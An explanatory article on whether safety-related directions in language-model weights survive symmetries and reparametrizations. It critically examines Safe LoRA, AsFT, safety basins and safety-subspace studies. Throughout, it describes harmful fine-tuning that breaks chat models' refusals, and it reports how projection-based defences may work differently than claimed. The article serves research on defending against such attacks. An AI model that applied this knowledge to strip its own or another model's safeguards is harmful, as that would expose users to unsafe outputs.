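# Do safety directions in a language model's weights survive symmetry and reparametrization?

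## What is a safety direction in weight space, and why might it depend on coordinates?

A large language model is a function that takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers in the matrices that transform the text as it passes through the network. If the weights are listed in a fixed order, the model is one point in a space with billions of axes, one for each weight, and changing any weight moves the point. Researchers use this picture to measure how far safety training moved a model, in which direction, and at what angle to the movement that some other training produced.

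This picture is easy to use, because anyone who can download two models can subtract one's weights from the other's. But it assumes a particular way of writing the weights down and of measuring distance between them, and many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. A direction in this space could therefore be a fact about the model or only about one way of writing it down, depending on what happens to the direction when the same model is written differently.

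### Checkpoints and their differences

To build a chat model, developers first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text. The base model continues whatever text it receives and has few safeguards. Developers then train it further on instructions, human preferences and examples of refusal to produce an aligned model. Meta, for instance, released both a base and a chat version of Llama 2. Each release is a checkpoint, a saved copy of all the weights at one moment of training. Users often fine-tune the chat version, meaning they train it further on their own data.

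Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so for GPT-3 each new task produces another 175 billion numbers to store. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only an addition BA, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. B has r columns and A has r rows, and r is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million.

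In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of studying the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. They subtracted the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after, and called this weight difference a task vector. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting weight difference from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while the model's fit to ordinary text barely worsened. Using a random vector with the same size in each layer instead left the share at 4.8%, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its length.

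Two weight differences carry most of the argument about safety:

- The alignment direction is the weights of the aligned model minus the weights of its base model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, use this definition for the whole model, and other work applies it one layer at a time.
- The harmful direction is the change in weights that results from fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful examples, such as dangerous requests with compliant answers.

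The first name is too specific, because the subtraction does not separate refusal from the other differences between a chat model and its base model. Those differences include everything the later training taught the chat model, such as how to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

"Safety direction" can also mean a direction among a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for a particular prompt. Comparisons between activations can depend on coordinates too. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports that cosines between activations can change substantially under transformations that preserve the model's function.

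### Angles, projections and singular vectors

The dot product of two vectors, or lists of numbers, is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (3, 4) · (2, 1) = 6 + 4 = 10. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (3, 4) has length 5. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, which means they are nearly parallel. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when the cosine is zero, as with (3, 4) and (4, −3).

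Projecting a vector u onto a vector v keeps the part of u that lies along v and discards the rest. The formula is (u·v / v·v) v. For example, projecting (3, 4) onto the first axis gives (3, 0). The same formula works for matrices if we treat each matrix as a long list of its entries, and the dot product is then called the Frobenius inner product.

The change to a single layer is a matrix, and the singular value decomposition finds its directions by writing it as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are orthogonal input directions, and the columns of U are orthogonal output directions. The diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, give how strongly the matrix stretches each input direction into the corresponding output direction. A matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 0.1) has singular values 5 and 0.1, so almost all its effect is along the first axis. The span of the leading singular vectors is called a singular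 subspace. A LoRA change of rank 8 has at most eight non-zero singular values. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) relies on results of this kind when it states that refusal training puts safety into a low-rank subspace.

### Symmetry and reparametrization

There are two quite different ways to change the numbers and keep the model, and discussions of safety directions often run them together.

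A tiny network with one input x and two hidden units, the intermediate quantities that a layer computes, could have the output 5σ(2x) + 7σ(3x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Its weights are (2, 3, 5, 7). Swapping the two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weights to (3, 2, 7, 5) but leaves the output the same, because it only reorders the sum. This swap is a symmetry, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines as an action on the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. The two weight settings are different points, about 3.2 units apart, yet the difference between them corresponds to no change in behaviour.

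If the same swap of units is applied to every checkpoint under comparison, the entries of each weight difference are reordered in the same way, so the dot products between differences don't change. A transformation that preserves dot products is called an isometry. Other symmetries stretch some weights and shrink others to compensate, which can change the dot products.

A reparametrization describes the same model in different coordinates. If a model has two positive scale parameters, currently (1, 10), a programmer might store them as logarithms, as is often done with positive quantities, and the same model would then have coordinates (0, 2.30). Suppose one training run adds 0.1 to both original parameters, and another adds 0.1 to the first and subtracts 0.1 from the second. In the original coordinates, the changes are (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), which are orthogonal. In logarithmic coordinates,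 the same changes are roughly (0.095, 0.010) and (0.095, −0.010), which are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98, even though each run still produces the same model.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes symmetries from reparametrizations. A symmetry maps a parameter space to itself and involves a single function. A reparametrization maps one parameter space onto another, so it involves two functions, one for each set of coordinates, which give the same output whenever their inputs represent the same model.

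They also show that the second problem has a general solution. Computing a cosine requires a metric, which is a rule that assigns lengths and angles to small changes in the weights. The ordinary dot product uses the Euclidean metric, and because that metric needs no extra symbols, people forget to convert it when they change coordinates. At the point (1, 10), converting it to logarithmic coordinates gives a rule that multiplies products of changes in the second coordinate by 100. Under that rule, the two small changes are orthogonal again. The conversion is exact only for infinitesimal changes. Safety training moves a model by a finite amount, so under a nonlinear change of coordinates such as the logarithm, the converted metric gives only approximate lengths and angles for the difference between two checkpoints.

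Careful conversion between coordinates preserves the analyst's original metric, but it doesn't justify choosing the Euclidean metric in the first place. The main alternative is the Fisher matrix, which measures a weight change by its effect on the model's output distribution. Conversion also doesn't address symmetry, which Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave to future work. Two checkpoints that behave identically can still yield different angles, even in the same space and under the same metric.

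Papers differ in what they call a reparametrization. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) uses "reparameterization" for transformations that are symmetries in the sense above. Hu and colleagues call their factorisation BA a "reparametrization", although it is not one-to-one, since doubling B and halving A gives the same product.

### What it means for a direction to survive

A safety direction could "survive" a change of weights or coordinates in three senses, and a result that holds in one sense may fail in another.

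In the strictest sense of survival, the cosine, projection or singular value stays exactly the same, and we call it invariant under the transformation. Invariance is always relative to a particular transformation, since a cosine that is invariant under reordering the hidden units may not be invariant under rescaling them.

The claim that two directions are nearly orthogonal may still hold after a change of coordinates, even if the cosine between them changes. If the cosine moved from 0.001 to 0.01, for example, the directions would still be nearly orthogonal. Comparative claims are more fragile. "The harmful direction is closer to orthogonal than a random direction is" could become false while both cosines remained tiny. In the logarithmic example, even near-orthogonality is lost.

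Finally, the intervention may survive. This means that adding a weight difference to a model still changes its behaviour as intended after a symmetry has altered the model, provided the weight difference is transformed in the same way. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) tests this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with a LoRA adapter for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Sweeney reordered the model's internal coordinates and flipped the signs of some, in a way that preserves the model's outputs. Accuracy with the adapter was 0.945 before the change and 0.944 after it, when he transformed the adapter in the same way. When he reordered the adapter but left out the sign flips, accuracy fell to 0.523, about the same as without an adapter.

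This works because these symmetries act linearly, so transforming the sum of a model and a weight difference gives the same result as transforming each and then adding. Any weight difference passes this test, even one unrelated to safety. Passing shows that a direction is usable, but does not show whether its angle to another direction means anything.

The guarantee holds only when the two models are exact rewritings of each other. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, took the weight difference from fine-tuning one image model to read house numbers and added it to a second model with the same design but different pretraining. The second model's accuracy fell by 22 points, from 46%. When they first reordered the weight difference to match the second model's units, adding it raised accuracy by 3.64 points. The first model scored above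 95% after fine-tuning, so most of the benefit still did not carry over. If two models differ in width or depth, the weight difference has the wrong shape to be added directly. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, avoid this problem by transferring the change in activations that fine-tuning causes, then solving for new weights that reproduce it.

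### Why the choice matters for defences

Some defences use these angles to restrict fine-tuning updates. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) modifies a model after fine-tuning. For each layer, it computes the alignment direction as a matrix V, builds from V an operator C meant to project onto a safety-aligned subspace, and applies C to the layer's LoRA update. If the cosine between the original and projected updates falls below a threshold, it uses the projected one. A good balance of safety and usefulness required projecting about 11% of layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AsFT instead acts during training, penalising the part of each update that is orthogonal to the alignment direction.

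Both calculations use the Euclidean metric on the weights as published. Hsu and colleagues explicitly "assume that the weight space is well-structured" and use the Frobenius inner product as its geometry. In the example with two scale parameters, suppose the first run is alignment and the second is a user's fine-tuning. In plain coordinates, the user's update is orthogonal to alignment, so a projection deletes it and a penalty applies to all of it. In logarithmic coordinates, the projection turns it into almost a full extra step of alignment, and the penalty applies to only about 4% of its squared length. Applying the same defence in these two coordinate systems, with the same starting model and user data, would therefore produce two models that behave differently.

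Milder changes, such as rescaling every weight by the same factor, can matter too. The faster of Safe LoRA's two operators is C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the length of V. Suppose a programmer stored every weight at three times its value and had the software divide by three before use. No angle would change, but C would triple, and the projected update, converted back to the original units, would be three times too large. The slower operator, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, would stay the same, so it would not cause this error.

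The defences still have a real, measured effect on harmful answers in the coordinates in which developers release their models. The explanation for that effect is more open to doubt, because it treats the angle as a property of safety itself. It is also less certain that a threshold tuned on one checkpoint will suit another that computes the same function with different weights.

Kim measured a case where the choice of coordinates changed a decision, though the decision was based on gradients (the slopes that training follows) and not weight differences. Kim wrote one sentiment classifier in two weight settings that made identical predictions, then used gradient sizes in each to choose 22 attention heads (the units that relate words to one another) to remove. The two selections differed in four heads. After pruning, one model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, close to guessing on a task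 with two possible answers.

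## What has been claimed about aligned and harmful directions?

Ilharco and colleagues showed with task arithmetic that adding or subtracting a weight difference can change a model's behaviour predictably. Later work on safety also subtracted weights, and claimed that the alignment direction marks out a region of weight space in which a model stays safe, and that harmful fine-tuning leaves this region at right angles to that direction. Whether this geometry explains why Safe LoRA and AsFT reduce harmful answers depends on what counts as a small angle in a space with millions of dimensions, and on what their projection formulas compute.

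### Safe LoRA and the alignment direction

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. Hsu and colleagues designed Safe LoRA to prevent this, hypothesizing that a large gap between an update and its projection onto the alignment direction is "the root cause of the observed safety risks".

In their harshest test, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on nothing but 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 then rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5. Fine-tuning raised the average rating from 1.058 to 4.66, and the share of requests the model did not refuse from 3.03% to 95.76%. When they projected the update in every layer, the two figures fell to 1.055 and 3.03%. With the projection, the model scored 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness, compared with 6.31 for the original chat model.

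These scores are so close to the original model's that the projection may simply have removed the update. Removing it would lose nothing useful here, because the model learned nothing useful from the 100 examples.

Hsu and colleagues also ran a more informative test on a mixed dataset, adding the same 100 harmful examples to 1,000 examples of dialogue summaries. They projected only the seven LoRA updates that fell below their similarity threshold. The harmfulness score fell from 2.63 to 1.297, about the level that fine-tuning on the summaries alone produced (1.27). Summary quality, measured by word overlap with reference answers, hardly changed (50.66% before, 49.79% after). So changing a few layers removed most of the harm and kept the new skill. The alignment direction did contribute here, since it determined which layers to change. But this test doesn't show whether it picks them better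 than a simpler rule would, such as taking the layers with the largest updates.

### Safety basins

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen, Hull and Chau, 2024) studies how safety changes as a model's weights move away from their aligned values. As Yang and colleagues describe the method, it moves the weights θ of an aligned model along a direction d to θ + αd, for a range of step sizes α. At each point it measures the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers. Using two directions gives a surface instead of a curve. Peng and colleagues found that random perturbations leave safety intact within a region around the aligned model, and that safety declines sharply outside it. They called this region the safety basin.

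The size of a basin depends on how the directions are scaled. Yang and colleagues adopt a procedure that draws two directions from a Gaussian distribution, makes them orthogonal, and rescales each layer's part of a direction to the length of that layer's weights. A step of α = 0.1 then changes each layer's weights by a tenth of their length. The rescaling is meant to remove the effect of symmetries that stretch some weights and shrink others, so the basin plots partly correct for the choice of coordinates, while the cosines and the penalty in AsFT do not.

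AsFT replaces the two random axes with the alignment direction and a harmful direction. Yang and colleagues obtained the harmful direction by fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful samples, and measured how far each model could move along each axis before it crossed a safety threshold.

| Model | Tolerated step along the alignment direction | Tolerated step along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
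| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call the resulting shape a narrow safety basin, long in the alignment direction and thin across it. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, they go further and say that any move into the orthogonal space risks a fall off a "safety cliff".

The measurements support the first description better than the second. Random directions are also nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, and the model tolerates the random perturbations that make up the original safety basin, so being orthogonal to alignment can't be what makes a direction dangerous. The space orthogonal to a single vector contains every dimension but one, so it includes many harmless directions as well as harmful ones.

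A short step along the harmful direction breaks safety, which is also unsurprising because training on harmful examples selected that direction for this effect. A comparison with updates of the same length from harmless fine-tuning would be more informative.

Two details of the method also affect how to read the table. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the answer to one of 80 adversarial prompts contained no refusal phrase. A model too damaged to write sentences produces no refusal phrases either, so this measure can't distinguish a model that complies from one that is broken. The layer-by-layer rescaling also changes the direction, so the plotted axis is no longer the line that joins the base model to the aligned one. For example, if alignment training changed one layer by 5% of its length and another by 0.05%, a step along the rescaled axis changes both by the same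 percentage. Relative to the first layer, the second then moves a hundred times further than it did in alignment training.

### Near-orthogonality and chance

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on between 10 and 500 examples from each of four harmful datasets and computed the cosine between each harmful direction and the alignment direction. The average was 6.30 × 10⁻⁴, about one-thirteenth of the 8.488 × 10⁻³ they report for random directions. They conclude that harmful updates are more orthogonal to alignment than expected by chance, and that the alignment direction therefore encodes significant safety features.

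The chance level can be calculated. Take two random vectors in n dimensions and turn the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. If the second vector has length one, the cosine is simply its first entry. The squares of its n entries add up to one, so the average square is 1/n, and for large n the entry follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. The mean absolute value of a bell curve centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives

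mean |cosine| ≈ √(2/(πn)).

A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, so its chance level is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. The chance level for all nearly seven billion weights in Llama-2-7B is about 1 × 10⁻⁵.

Both reported averages are above these chance levels. The average for harmful directions is about three times the single-matrix level, and the average for random directions is about 44 times. By this standard, harmful updates are slightly less orthogonal to alignment than chance predicts. Yang and colleagues also list the harmful average for each of four datasets. Three are between 7.4 and 8.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the fourth is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is below chance for one matrix but above chance for the whole model.

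The random baseline is harder to explain. Its mean of 8.49 × 10⁻³ is the chance level for a space of about 8,800 dimensions, but even the smallest of the model's weight matrices has far more entries than that. Rescaling the layers, as in the basin plots, can't produce this mean, because however the analyst weights independent Gaussian matrices, the expected absolute cosine stays at or below the chance level for the smallest matrix.

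The baseline also varies surprisingly little. Yang and colleagues report a spread of about 0.3% around each random average, whereas the absolute cosines of individual random vectors would scatter by about three-quarters of their mean. Each figure may average tens of thousands of cosines between much shorter vectors, such as single rows of the matrices. Alternatively, the random vectors may not have been centred on zero and may have shared a constant component with the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues do not state how they drew the random vectors.

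The comparison depends on how the harmful cosines were computed, which is not reported. If they are also averages of absolute values over short vectors, they lie well below the chance level for such vectors, and harmful updates are closer to orthogonal to the alignment direction than chance predicts. If they are ordinary cosines between whole matrices or whole models, the two columns measure different quantities, and the claim of unusual orthogonality has no support.

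The small cosines do show that harmful examples can break a model's refusals without undoing most of what alignment training changed. A fine-tuning run that retraced alignment training back to the base model would have a cosine of −1 with the alignment direction, and the harmful updates are nowhere near that value. But almost any update unrelated to alignment would also be far from −1, so the natural comparison is with harmless fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues derived benign directions for this purpose, but their published table gives cosines only for harmful and random ones.

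They also argue that both directions have a low-rank structure. They measure this by effective rank, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values divided by the largest one. It is about 700 for the alignment direction and averages 179 for the harmful ones, which they compare with a full rank of about 4,000. That comparison exaggerates how concentrated the directions are. Even a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian entries has an effective rank of only about 1,740, because its singular values are spread between zero and the maximum. Both directions are still more concentrated than random noise, but by a smaller factor than the comparison with full rank suggests.

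AsFT's main experiments use LoRA with rank 8, so the effective rank of an update cannot exceed eight. The harmful directions in the cosine table have an average effective rank of 179, so they must come from full fine-tuning or from adapters of much higher rank. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the angles on one kind of update and applied the penalty mostly to another.

### What the projection formulas compute

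AsFT adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖², with C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ.

Here ΔW is the fine-tuning update, d is the alignment direction, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix C is meant to project onto the alignment direction, but what it does depends on whether d is a vector or a matrix.

| Form of d and C | Effect of C on an update | Part of the update that the penalty covers |
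|---|---|---|
| d as one long vector, exact formula | Keeps one direction among millions | Almost all of it |
| d as a full-rank square matrix, exact formula | Leaves the update unchanged | None of it |
| d as a matrix, faster formula C = ddᵀ/‖d‖ | Shrinks the update, strongly if d is small | Almost all of it if d is small |

In the vector case, the penalty equals the squared length of the update multiplied by one minus the squared cosine. With a cosine of 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, the penalty leaves out about 0.00004% of the squared length, which is the part along the alignment direction. AsFT would then be almost identical to a plain penalty on distance from the starting weights, a standard way to limit how much a model changes during fine-tuning. Replacing the alignment direction with any other direction would make hardly any difference.

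The matrix case gives the opposite result. If d is square and has full rank, it has an inverse, and d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ simplifies to d d⁻¹(dᵀ)⁻¹dᵀ, which is the identity. The "safety subspace" is then the whole space, and the penalty is always zero. An effective rank of 700 does not prevent this, because a matrix can have a few dominant singular values and still have 4,096 nonzero ones.

Yang and colleagues' experiments rule out a penalty of zero. They trained a model on AGNEWS, a dataset of news articles to sort by topic, with harmful examples mixed in. Raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 1 reduced the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0%, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. At λ = 100, the unsafe share was 0.8%, but accuracy had fallen to 74.5%. A plain distance penalty would produce the same pattern, since a strong enough one prevents the model from learning the task at all.

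A longer version of the AsFT paper uses Safe LoRA's faster formula, C = ddᵀ/‖d‖, to save computation. This formula multiplies the i-th singular direction of d by σᵢ²/‖d‖, where σᵢ is the corresponding singular value. It is therefore not a projection, which would multiply each singular direction by one or zero.

The effective rank limits these multipliers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the sum of the singular values is at most √4096 = 64 times ‖d‖. If that sum is 700 times the largest singular value, then ‖d‖ is at least 700/64, or 10.9, times the largest singular value, so no multiplier exceeds ‖d‖/120. For a multiplier to reach 1, ‖d‖ would have to be about 120. That would require a typical change of 0.03 per weight, which is roughly as large as the weights in a model of this size. If the typical change were 0.001, the formula would keep at most 3.4% of any update, and AsFT's penalty would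 cover at least 93% of the update's squared length, whatever its direction.

The same arithmetic suggests that Safe LoRA mostly deletes the updates it selects. One of Hsu and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They fine-tuned a copy of the chat model on a few harmful samples, then subtracted the copy's weights from the chat model's to get a second alignment matrix. Apart from its sign, that matrix is a harmful direction. A true projection onto it should preserve much of another harmful update, yet this version of Safe LoRA made the model about as safe as the usual version did. An operator that shrinks every update would produce that result with either matrix.

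Using the exact formula, Hsu and colleagues report a harmfulness score of 1.18 after training on the 100 harmful examples. The formula should change nothing when the matrix is square and full-rank, so the score should have stayed at 4.66. Either some of their alignment matrices lacked full rank, or the computation departed from the formula. Rounding error is one possible cause of such a departure, because inverting VᵀV can amplify it when some singular values are very small.

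This problem affects Safe LoRA's choice of layers less, because shrinking the projected update by a constant factor doesn't change its cosine with the original update. The alignment direction can therefore affect which layers Safe LoRA modifies, even if the modification comes close to deleting the update in those layers.

### Harmful scores and the ablation

AsFT performs well against other defences, whatever its penalty computes. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, replacing 10% of the data for each with harmful examples. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen malicious instructions that a separate model judged unsafe. Three of the other defences use extra data: SafeInstr adds examples of safe answers, BEA trains a hidden trigger that brings out safe behaviour, and Lisa trains on alignment data while limiting how far the weights drift.

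| Method | Average harmful score (%) | Average task performance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.5 | 63.1 |
| BEA | 17.1 | 62.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 14.5 | 62.2 |
| SafeInstr | 13.6 | 59.9 |
| Lisa, from the chat model | 10.8 | 63.0 |
| AsFT | 6.9 | 65.6 |

The paper's 7.60% improvement over Safe LoRA is the difference in percentage points between 14.5 and 6.9. Averaged over Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen-2 and Gemma-2 on the AGNEWS task, the harmful score was 43.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 12.2% with Safe LoRA and 7.6% with AsFT. With full fine-tuning, AsFT reduced the average harmful score on AGNEWS from 21.95% to 4.99%. Safe LoRA did slightly better when the harmful examples came from the HarmBench dataset, scoring 2.0% against 2.4% for AsFT.

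The AsFT results on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, are inconsistent. In the main results, replacing ordinary fine-tuning with AsFT raises accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%. In the experiment that varies λ, the same change lowers accuracy from 26.0% to 23.8%. AsFT reduces the harmful score in both, to 14.4% in the first and 3.2% in the second.

None of the other defences in the comparison is a plain distance penalty. Lisa comes closest, and on AGNEWS it reduced the harmful score only from 17.6% to 16.8%, while AsFT reached 4.0%. This suggests that limiting drift is not enough, but the evidence is weak because Lisa also trains on different data and may constrain the weights less tightly.

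As evidence that the direction matters, Yang and colleagues report an experiment in which they reversed the penalty, so that it restricted movement along the alignment direction and left orthogonal movement free. Because harmful scores stayed high at every value of λ, they conclude that the two kinds of movement affect safety differently.

The projection should produce this outcome whether or not d is related to safety. If d is a single vector, the reversed penalty restricts only one dimension among millions, so it barely affects fine-tuning. With the faster formula and a small d, the reversed penalty multiplies the update by a number close to zero before measuring its length, so it again restricts very little. A random vector in place of the alignment direction should give the same results, with low harmful scores when the penalty covers everything except that vector and high scores when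 it covers only that vector. The ablation would need this random control to isolate the contribution of alignment.

Results from a variant of AsFT for models without a public base version suggest more strongly that direction matters. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned on harmful data to find harmful directions, then guided training towards the space orthogonal to them. With 10% harmful examples on AGNEWS, the harmful score fell from 17.6% to 9.6%, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 84.0%. If this variant penalises only movement along the harmful directions, it leaves nearly all other movement free, so a general limit on how far the weights move cannot explain its effect. The variant protected the model less well than standard AsFT, and it used no alignment direction.

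## Are these directions specific to safety?

Yang and colleagues did not compare ablating the alignment direction with ablating a random one. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, included random controls in a broader test of whether the alignment direction is specific to safety. They subtract and project the weights as published, so their objection applies even if one accepts Euclidean geometry. They studied the base and aligned versions of five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

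### Keeping only the alignment subspace

For each weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of the alignment direction and took the first k columns of U, written U_k. The span of these columns is their candidate for a safety subspace, and P = U_kU_kᵀ projects onto it. They varied k from 1% to 99% of the maximum rank.

They then fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems, and separately on 4,000 harmful questions with compliant answers. Each run produced a weight difference Δ, which they edited in two ways before adding it back to the aligned weights W:

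- parallel projection, W + PΔ, keeps only the part of the update inside the subspace
- orthogonal projection, W + (I − P)Δ, removes that part and keeps the rest.

Their energy-kept ratio, ‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖², is the share of the update's squared length that lies inside the subspace. They repeated everything with two controls. One used k singular vectors drawn at random from the alignment direction's full set, and the other used the leading singular vectors of a random matrix.

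Harmful and mathematical updates did not differ in how much energy they had in the subspace, as they should if it were specific to safety. The ratio rose linearly with k for both updates and all three kinds of subspace. A modest concentration in the first few directions could still be hard to see in such a plot, because at the smallest k a doubling would only raise the ratio from about 1% to 2%.

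Behaviour did depend on which directions they kept. The table compares the leading half of the singular vectors with a random half. Accuracy is the share of GSM8K problems solved after mathematical training. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's average rating, from 1 (safest) to 5, of answers to harmful requests after harmful training.

| Model | Accuracy, aligned → full update | Leading half | Random half | Harmfulness, aligned → full update | Leading half | Random half |
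|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |

In every model, the leading half preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to these directions whatever it is learning. The result also fits poorly with AsFT's narrow safety basin, in which movement along the alignment direction is safe, because the part of a harmful update inside the alignment subspace did more damage than a random part of about the same size. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since the subspace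 contains many directions besides the alignment direction.

In Ponkshe and colleagues' figures, the leading directions amplify harmfulness more than accuracy on average, although the paper says they amplify both equally. Measured as a share of the full update's effect, the leading half's advantage over the random half averages about 22 percentage points for harmfulness and 14 for accuracy. The alignment subspace may therefore matter somewhat more for harm than for mathematics. This evidence is weak because the scores have no error bars and the accuracies are rounded. In Llama-2 7B, a change of 0.01 in accuracy is a tenth of the full update's effect.

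An alignment direction mixes safety with everything else a chat model learns, so Ponkshe and colleagues also made a purer version by fine-tuning the base models on only the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled for safety. The leading directions again amplified both behaviours. However, this training made the models only slightly safer. It lowered the harmfulness of Llama-2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own chat version scored 1.74. The outcome was the same for a Llama-3.2 1B model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

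### Removing the subspace

A developer who wants to clean up a customer's fine-tuning run would use the orthogonal projection. To imitate this, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. In Llama-2 7B, this training raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08.

Removing more of the leading alignment directions from the update lowered both accuracy and harmfulness. Accuracy fell more than when random directions were removed, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so targeting the alignment subspace was slightly worse than removing random directions. Restricting the projection to a single layer didn't help either, in any of the ten layers tested in the smallest Qwen model.

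In the two smaller Qwen models, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within about a point at every setting, so harmfulness did not fall because the projections had broken the models. Refusals of harmless requests stayed between 3% and 6%, so it did not fall because the models had started refusing everything.

Some of the scores should be read with caution. For Llama-2 7B, at the three lowest settings of k, both random controls have the same harmfulness scores to two decimal places after mixed training as after purely harmful training. That would be a surprising coincidence for two different updates. The broad pattern across five models doesn't depend on these entries, but small differences between the methods are weak evidence.

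### Which updates overlap

Perhaps safety has a subspace of its own somewhere other than the leading alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with each other. For each update they took the fewest leading singular vectors that capture a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the resulting k₁ and k₂ vectors, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

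The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. A random unit vector in d dimensions has, on average, k₂/d of its squared length in a subspace of k₂ dimensions. Summing this over the k₁ basis vectors of the other subspace gives k₁k₂/d, and dividing by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ gives a chance level of max(k₁, k₂)/d. Two random subspaces of 100 and 400 dimensions in a space of 4,096 would have an overlap of about 0.10.

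Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so a dedicated safety subspace should appear in both. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance predicts, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. The mathematical and harmful updates overlapped more than the alignment and harmful updates did. In the models that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned, the closest pair was the mathematical update and the safety update.

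The training recipe may explain part of this. Ponkshe and colleagues ran the mathematical and harmful training from the same checkpoint, with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size, whereas the alignment update came from a company's much longer training. When they used their own recipe for the safety tuning too, the safety update was closer to the mathematical one. Comparing pairs of harmless updates trained with different recipes would show how much overlap the recipe alone produces.

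The overlap measure also does not depend on sign. An update and its exact reverse span the same subspace, so their overlap is 1 even though one undoes the other. Safety could depend on which way the weights move along directions that every task uses, and neither the overlap nor the energy-kept ratio would detect this difference.

### Why unrelated updates share directions

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, offer a reason for updates to share directions that has nothing to do with safety. Suppose a matrix W turns an input activation a into an output y = Wa. Training computes the upstream gradient δ, which is the slope of the loss with respect to y. The gradient for W is then a sum over tokens,

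∇L = Σ δaᵀ.

Every row of δaᵀ is a multiple of a. If the activations all lie close to (1, 0), then every row of the gradient is close to a multiple of (1, 0), whatever the model is learning. Real activations are similarly concentrated. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, 50 of 2,048 directions carry 30–42% of the energy of the inputs to attention. The activation covariance therefore shapes the input side of an update under any objective, while the upstream gradients shape its output side.

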